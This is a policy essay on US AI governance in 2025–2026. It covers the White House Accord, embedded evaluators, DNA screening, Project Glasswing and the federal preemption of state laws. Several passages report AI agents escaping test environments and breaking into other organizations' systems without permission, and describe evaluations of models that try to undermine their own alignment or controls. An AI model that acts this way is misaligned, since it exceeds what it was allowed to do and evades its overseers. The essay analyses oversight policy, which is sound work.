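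Developers that expect to be beyond the reach of American courts have even less reason to join. A Chinese company that publishes a model's weights gains little from immunity in California, so the scheme does almost nothing about someone who uses such a model to make a biological weapon. American developers of open-weight models might be more interested. Ball argues that any liability for misuse would in effect hold them liable without fault, because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards. He imagines a certifier with separate standards for open models. But those standards would have to leave out safeguards that users can remove, because the developers cannot guarantee them.

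Customers could give developers another reason to join. Ball expects companies in regulated industries to value a government-backed certificate, perhaps more than developers would fear an ordinary fine. Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products since the 1890s, is a good precedent. Certification is usually voluntary in the United States, but retailers and building codes often require a mark from a recognized laboratory. A bank could refuse to buy an uncertified model, although it would care more about the safety of its own data than about the risk of a pandemic.

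### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for no license, immunity or commission. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them too. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

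The sentence about models breaking into systems was clearly a response to incidents that AI companies had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws or regulations might eventually adopt the same measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

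The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

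These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, since anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Judging the quality of the audit will be harder. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that the company did not write, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors of American public companies. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, who will measure it against internal standards that may not exist until a month after the auditor is hired. The auditor then reports to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to tell the public or the government what the auditor found.

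### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories have already given outsiders access, on quite different terms. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12.

The case for access of this kind is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually seen only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did this much earlier in development, so even a perfect test of the finished model would have come too late. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use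 of a model, and testing the model alone cannot reveal these risks. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it stands to gain from such access, but its argument is sound.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, both of which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

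In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements.

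| Evaluator | What it examines | Duration | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and practices, with access close to an employee's | Ongoing | Risk assessments, with a note of any redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, during training, testing and internal use | Four months, with six people | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work |
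| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behavior such as deception | Six weeks | Its assessment of the scope and quality of those tests |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found access under OpenAI's program much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI started the program without being forced to. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the program plausibly satisfies the accord, which suggests that the accord requires little. OpenAI may still expand the program after this first phase.

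An auditor's right to report on redactions matters. When Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the November study of its research speed, METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the public evidence is limited, though they still have to trust METR about the rest.

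Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on that trust. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

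METR's conduct since then weakens the first complaint. Within weeks of starting work on site, it publicly faulted Anthropic for understating how much AI had accelerated the company's research, which a captured auditor would not do. But one evaluator's good behavior does not replace independence rules, and Anthropic's other evaluators may be less willing to offend a client.

Gyges is right about authority, as Amodei's comparison with banks shows. Bank supervisors have a legal right to be in the bank, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. But Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's only sanction is to tell the public, which has some force as long as Anthropic cares what the public thinks.

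### What happened to the 2023 promises

Five of the accord's six signatories had already made voluntary commitments to the White House under President Biden. These included promises to test models internally and externally before release, protect model weights against theft, and report publicly on what new models could do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among seven companies that signed in July 2023. Nvidia and seven others followed in September, when The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that companies would face no punishment for breaking the commitments.

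In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani later scored 16 signatories on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept these promises. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The study could count only what companies disclosed, so a zero means that outsiders had no way to tell whether a company's security was good or poor.

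Even easily checked promises were not always kept on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation about three weeks later. Companies had promised reports for all significant new public releases, but each company decided which releases were significant, so Google could argue that an experimental one did not qualify.

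The promises did some good. Outside testing before release became common among the leading developers, and the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the federal testing office in 2024 built on it. But companies kept the promises that suited them, and those with the lowest scores suffered no evident penalty. The 2026 accord improves on the earlier promises by naming tasks and dates, but it also has no evident penalty for a company that doesn't do what it said.

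### When a company breaks its word

The White House can embarrass a company that misses a deadline, or threaten its federal contracts, but it cannot sue anyone for breaking the accord. An auditor can resign and, if its contract allows, explain why in public.

The board committee may matter more than it seems to, because shareholders in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk of the business. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a suit against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. If an auditor warned a board committee that a company could not contain its agents and the directors ignored it, the warning would be powerful evidence against them. But these suits are hard to win, and any damages usually go to the company, not to the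 people it harmed.

Consumer protection law offers a more direct route. If a company advertises independent audits that never take place, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat that as deception, as the FTC has long done with broken privacy promises. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking such promises, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. A voluntary statement can therefore lead to a very large penalty, but this may take two rounds of enforcement and seven years.

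A claim based on the accord would be harder to bring. Few people choose a chatbot because of its auditor, so the FTC might struggle to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A company that openly abandoned its promise would also be harder to accuse of deception than one that pretended to keep it. It is also unclear whether the agency would act. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, so the FTC should know exactly what they promised but may find it awkward to sue over a deal he helped arrange.

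California's disclosure law, SB 53, can turn some of these promises into duties because it requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. If OpenAI promised in its framework to have a yearly independent audit of its controls and then skipped one, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty without showing that anyone was deceived or hurt. But OpenAI could avoid the penalty by deleting the promise before the audit was due, as long as it published its reasons.

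## Can society defend itself instead of restricting models?

Audits, lawsuits and disclosure rules are meant to make AI developers more careful, so they have little effect on a careless company abroad or a model that anyone can download. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, assume that dangerous abilities will spread anyway. They want society to strengthen the defenses an attacker would have to get past, for example by patching software, filtering email and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They call this approach resilience.

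### Harm depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) begins by arguing that a model has little information about the purpose of a request. Its example is a phishing email, which lures someone to a malicious website. The email itself is ordinary, perhaps a deadline reminder with a link. The danger is in the website, which is not part of the model's input. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email. Mail filters and lists of malicious sites are better defenses, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

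Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned similarly about biological weapons. They argued that information about pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells safely and spreading the result. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They made an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also thought that training models to refuse some requests was useful, but that it should not be the main defense.

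*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that some safety measures do belong in the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, and the argument from context has weakened as AI has changed. An agent that researches a company's staff, writes the email and uses the stolen password has most of the attacker's plan in its context, while a model asked only for the email has almost none of it. The company hosting a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account. Narayanan and Kapoor recognized this and suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. But an attacker can still divide the work among several services or run an open-weight model privately.

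In 2025 they developed these ideas into a wider program in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute. They describe resilience as preparing for harm before it occurs so that it does less damage. Their program includes early warning systems, more technical experts in government and incentives for defenders to use AI. It also includes transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, which puts them closer to SB 53 than to a16z on disclosure. They mainly oppose "nonproliferation", policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licenses and bans on open-weight models.

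### Measuring marginal risk

The case for restricting a model depends partly on how much danger it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess this for open-weight models, based on methods from computer security. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
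2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could build new defenses.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown that open-weight models increased the danger to society, though this did not make them wrong.

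The table applies the method to software that automatically finds security flaws. The middle column summarizes the answers Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024, and the last column updates them.

| Step | Answer in early 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Individual hackers, small groups and states use models to find flaws | Models can also build attacks and carry out many steps themselves |
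| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Much the same |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, defenders' own scans, rewards for reporting flaws | The same defenses, but some maintainers have more reports than they can handle |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers successfully using open-weight models this way | Kimi K3, due for open-weight release, took over a simulated company network in testing |
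| Ease of new defenses | Fairly easy, because defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | AI finds flaws faster than people fix them |
| Assumptions | Defenders invest in the best tools, and better models do not greatly favor attackers | Both are less certain |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk involving security flaws was low. That was reasonable in 2024, but later evidence has weakened the conclusion, and the assumptions they stated make it easy to see why. They found a considerable added risk for sexual deepfakes, because open image models let people with little skill make pictures of a particular person, and some could run on a phone.

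One difficulty with the method is choosing what to compare a model with. Suppose each of ten successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points. Each looks almost harmless beside the one before, but together they raise the chance by 20 points. A regulator would need to compare a new model both with the latest one and with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines but do not say which one a release decision should be based on. They also acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

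### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Resilience is especially appealing in biology, because someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs the materials. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to order, and some now have benchtop machines that produce it on site. Suppliers that screen orders verify the customer's identity and check that they have a legitimate use for the DNA. They also use software to compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order and can ask for an explanation or refuse to fill it.

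American suppliers of synthetic DNA long screened orders voluntarily. On November 5, 2026, the government issued a national screening policy, described in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

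The U.S. DNA screening policy is a condition of federal funding, so a supplier can still sell unscreened DNA to customers who receive none. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could close this gap with legislative text that already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for mandatory screening in both parties and in the industry, but also points to gridlock in Congress. Foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep their American customers, which would extend the policy's reach without a treaty.

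Specialists welcomed the policy but found other weaknesses. 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought some of its key terms were too vague to stop a determined buyer. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that attackers have other ways to obtain dangerous pathogens. The government told NIST to enforce the policy but did not give it enough money to do so.

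Tests have also shown that screening can fail. Esvelt and two colleagues reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. Suppliers updated their software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve quickly once someone finds a weakness, but finding weaknesses requires continued testing.

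The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even then, nearly one company in five might not screen, and an attacker needs only one of them to fill an order. The funder therefore also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which companies might let an order through.

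Screening DNA orders is itself a pre-emptive rule that requires approved companies and an agency to check them. It puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers instead of AI developers. That may be a good trade-off, since suppliers control something an attacker needs, but anyone who cites screening as a reason not to regulate AI should also support a law that makes screening universal.

### Project Glasswing

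In software, Anthropic has tried giving defenders a head start. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access and up to $100 million of free use to organizations that build or maintain important software.

Defenders quickly found many flaws. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

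Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs there were much slower. By late May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company acknowledged that the main obstacle had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them.

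Outside reviewers agreed that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, but not about how much it helped defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that it was significantly better at multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the British institute could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months (range 3 to 13) ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws.

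Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, but they had probably also spent far more on looking. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found only one minor flaw. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejected the idea that it found flaws better than other models and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. If other models could have found many of the same flaws, both defenders and attackers could have started looking sooner.

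The harshest review came from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public record of its findings in open-source software. By November 2 the record listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes, just 15 of them added since early September. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had earlier compared severity ratings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent as serious.

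The figure of 217 understates what the project achieved. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presented it as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone had fixed more flaws than that in Firefox. Anthropic later published a higher figure for open-source software, with confirmed patches for 629 of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it counted in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

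Even so, about seven in eight of those vulnerabilities had no confirmed patch almost eight months after the project began. In July, CAISI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind an earlier Claude model in hacking. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match Mythos Preview before maintainers patch these flaws. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. That will put pressure on maintainers but could also give attackers details of unfixed flaws. However, VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it could trace to Anthropic.

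More money for maintainers would help. Companies using another Claude model to repair their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers, according to Anthropic. Anthropic widened access to its security models in October, but experts told Todd that repairs remained the main difficulty (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

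### Should open-weight models stay unrestricted?

Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. A developer that immediately publishes a model's weights gives them to attackers and defenders at the same time.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting open-weight models would usually do more harm than good. Researchers can study these models in depth, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company. Defenders can use them without asking Anthropic for access. If most software relied on a few closed models, attackers could exploit one weakness across many systems, as they did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

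They also doubt that restrictions would work. The methods for building capable models are widely known, training keeps getting cheaper, and foreign developers don't need American permission. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026, they estimated that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Preserving that gap would require increasingly intrusive government controls. They compare such controls to federal attempts to restrict encryption, which later became the basis of online banking.

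These are good arguments against a permanent ban, but weaker ones against a delay. A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it to patch browsers and hospital systems. A legislature could require developers to give selected defenders access for a fixed period before publishing the weights of a model with strong hacking ability. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. Such a rule would not bind developers in China, but it would prevent an American company from being the first to make a new ability permanently available.

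Even Z.ai, a leading developer of open-weight models and the maker of GLM-5.2, sees a need for extra caution with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, argues that tests should raise an alarm at a lower level of ability for open models than for closed ones. It adds that misuse of the largest open models is mainly a risk from well-resourced groups, since running and modifying these models takes expensive computers and expertise.

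Tse and colleagues also count society's resilience as one of four factors that determine how dangerous a release is. By that reasoning, a model too risky to publish today might be safe once all DNA suppliers screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor's support for open models is conditional too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they list open releases among the policies that help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

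### What outside defenses cannot do

These defenses work whichever model an attacker uses. An American DNA supplier can refuse an order from someone who used a Chinese model, even though a California statute cannot make the Chinese company test that model. The defenses also help against attackers who use no AI, so the money spent on them is not wasted if the danger from AI turns out to be exaggerated.

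Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in their first essay that these defenses impose a great cost on the rest of society. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear part of it, but knew of no legal tool to make them do so. In their 2026 essay, they argue that resilience is still much cheaper than nonproliferation, which for nuclear weapons has required inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military force.

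That reply compares resilience with the most burdensome alternative. The essay calls an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 meets the first two criteria but not the third, and it would have covered only a handful of companies. A government could pass such a law and build resilience too.

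Resilience also needs many bodies to act, often under separate laws. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, and they think this explains why it has invested so little in resilience. The DNA policy, for example, appeared eighteen months after President Trump ordered a replacement for an earlier framework within 90 days. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that improving ordinary policymaking is hard but necessary, and that a country relying on restrictions alone would be unprepared if a breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train. Their argument is a good reason to start building defenses now, but it doesn't justify leaving developers without duties until those defenses are ready.

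They have become less confident that defenders will keep up. In 2025 they wrote that advances in finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. A year later they accepted that AI might upset the balance, leaving schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they called Glasswing important but insufficient. They take comfort from history, because the first internet worms and automated hacking tools also favored attackers until better software and security practices caught up. That is some reassurance about software, since a hospital can restore its computers from backups, but a pandemic could kill many people before there was a vaccine.

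Some harm happens before any outside defense can act. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, the conversation itself does the damage, so the remedy has to change the product or limit the teenager's access to it. Misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user, is a harder case. *AI as Normal Technology* treats a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they argue that secure infrastructure would also stop a rogue system.

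Secure infrastructure would help, but the first part of this reply is less convincing because in 2026 agents left their test environments and reached outside systems before their developers had given them any important task. Better security elsewhere can limit what such an agent does next, but only the developer can fix the model or the test environment it escaped from.

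## Should one federal rule replace state bills?

Many critics of SB 1047 thought Congress should write any rules for developers and that federal law should preempt (displace) any state laws. Developers would then have one set of rules instead of several. They could also end up with none if Congress removed the state laws without replacing them.

### Congress for models, states for misuse

OpenAI and Zoe Lofgren both said in 2024 that frontier safety was a federal matter. a16z applied its distinction between use and development to the question, proposing that Congress govern how companies build models, because they sell them in a national market, and that each state punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses within its borders.

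Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave Congress a fuller version of the argument in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025). He asked it to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models, arguing that those rules impose costs far outside the state and that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. Under his proposal, NIST and CAISI would oversee the safety of frontier models, and Congress could give them more money and authority. States would keep their general laws and still decide how their own police, schools and election officials use AI.

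Thierer also quoted Democratic governors who worried about a patchwork of state AI laws. Jared Polis, who had signed Colorado's AI Act, endorsed a pause on such laws. Kathy Hochul said in September 2025 that having different rules in each state was not a model for inspiring innovation, and signed New York's RAISE Act three months later.

Thierer made two complaints that do not fit together well. He said that companies will face dozens of conflicting rules, but also that California and New York will in effect set the rules for everyone, because a company that builds one model for the whole country will follow the strictest large state. If the second complaint is right, companies mostly face a single standard. The objection to that standard is serious, but it concerns democracy more than compliance costs, since people in Ohio never voted for the legislators who wrote it.

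### Does the Constitution already forbid these laws?

Writing for a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that some state AI laws may be invalid even if Congress never acts. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders or impose a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. Some courts also reject state laws that control business done entirely outside the state. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against Minnesota on this ground because its law limited what drugmakers could charge out-of-state wholesalers.

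Perault and Ramaswamy thought the RAISE Act, which Hochul had not yet signed, might fail the test of excessive burden. They argued that a company in Seattle could be liable because somebody else used its model in New York. The company could not keep an open-weight model out of the state or pass its costs on to users of a free product. They saw little benefit to justify this burden, since a malicious developer could complete the required paperwork and still release something harmful.

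The main obstacle to their argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The majority thought this was not enough to strike down the law, because farmers could change all their operations, set aside some of them for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy write that the four dissenting justices would have invalidated the law, but those justices would only have sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the law's burdens and benefits.

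Open-weight models differ from pork because nobody can keep a downloadable file out of New York, but the rest of the comparison helps a16z less. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse customers in one state, and California's SB 53 places its heavier duties only on large developers, not on the startups a16z worries about. To strike down a disclosure law, judges would also have to decide that the burden of writing reports clearly outweighs the benefit of protection against mass casualties. The constitutional claim is therefore weak against a disclosure law, but stronger against a state law that stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights anywhere in the country.

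A successful lawsuit would strike down one state's law but would not create a national rule, leaving Congress to decide what should replace the state law.

### Sandboxes and a right to compute

Until Congress acts, the R Street Institute wants states to choose lighter policies. Its study *The AI Terrible Ten*, first published by the American Consumer Institute, ranks the RAISE Act as the worst state law on frontier models. The study contrasts its list of bad policies with "four better models" and praises Montana and Utah. Thierer advised states to rely on general laws and consider training and education before new regulation. He also recommended sandboxes and "right to compute" laws.

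Montana passed a right-to-compute law in 2025. It allows the state to restrict people's private use of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This resembles the test courts apply to limits on free speech. But a legislature can amend its own statute, so the law mostly restrains state agencies and local governments.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product under relaxed rules for a limited time while officials watch what happens. Utah set up an office in 2024 that can sign such agreements with AI companies, offering lower penalties or time to correct a violation. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal version in September 2025, the SANDBOX Act. It would work in four steps:

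1. A company applies to the White House science office, lists the federal regulations it wants waived or changed, and explains the risks and how it will limit them.
2. The agency that enforces each regulation decides whether to agree. If it misses its deadline, the company gets the waiver, and if it refuses, the company can appeal to the science office.
3. The waiver lasts two years and the company can renew it for up to ten years in all. The company must report harmful incidents within 72 hours.
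4. The science office tells Congress which regulations it should amend or repeal.

Sandboxes make sense in regulated industries. A hospital might test an AI system that a rule written for human staff would forbid, and the results could help officials write a better rule. Sandboxes offer almost nothing on frontier safety, because frontier models face no federal safety rule that a sandbox could waive. The SANDBOX Act, which has not become law, would not displace state laws either.

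### From the moratorium to the executive order

Congress and the White House have produced several plans that affect state AI laws. The table lists the main ones whose terms are known.

| Plan | Duties for developers | Who would act | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | None | Courts, and officials controlling broadband grants | Would have suspended most AI-specific laws for ten years |
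| Executive order (December 2025) | None | Justice and Commerce Departments | None directly, but threatened lawsuits and loss of funds |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits | CAISI, Commerce Department, state attorneys general | Would bar laws on developing models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | The same, with more for the largest developers | A new Commerce official, US and state attorneys general | Would bar laws on three frontier safety subjects, with no end date |
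| Senate talks (September 2026) | Design models to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Would block state enforcement on certain risks |
| Anthropic's leaked draft (October 2026) | Outside evaluation | Federal government, through a court | Would override some laws |

The moratorium began in the House of Representatives, which passed it by one vote in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, with exceptions for laws that apply to everyone. Lofgren and every other Democrat who voted were against the bill, though its tax and health provisions gave them other reasons to oppose it.

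In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state could in theory keep its laws by declining the money. Forty state attorneys general objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version but soon withdrew her support. On July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote rejected a particularly bare form of preemption, though it is sometimes taken as a rejection of preemption in general. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Republican leaders tried again that autumn by seeking to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but failed.

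On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that pursued the same aim without Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, partly on the interstate commerce theory, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, and told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws except those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI.

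The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about presidents, because an executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. Agencies can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress, which has not clearly given any agency that authority over AI models.

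Political pressure can still work without legal power. In February 2026 the White House told legislators in Utah, a state R Street had praised for its light touch, that it opposed a Republican member's bill to require frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill did not become law.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was the first serious attempt to combine preemption with a federal standard. According to Bullock, Trahan agreed to support a preemptive bill after seeing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

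Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a requirement to publish safety frameworks that closely follows SB 53, including its revenue threshold, but with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation. CAISI would license private organizations to audit developers and judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

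Bullock thought the federal draft's approach was better than the state laws because federal officials could write detailed rules. Illinois requires audits by someone with "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit power to define that, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. California cannot make a company write a good framework. Bullock's example is xAI, whose framework complies with SB 53 but describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set minimum quality standards for frameworks.

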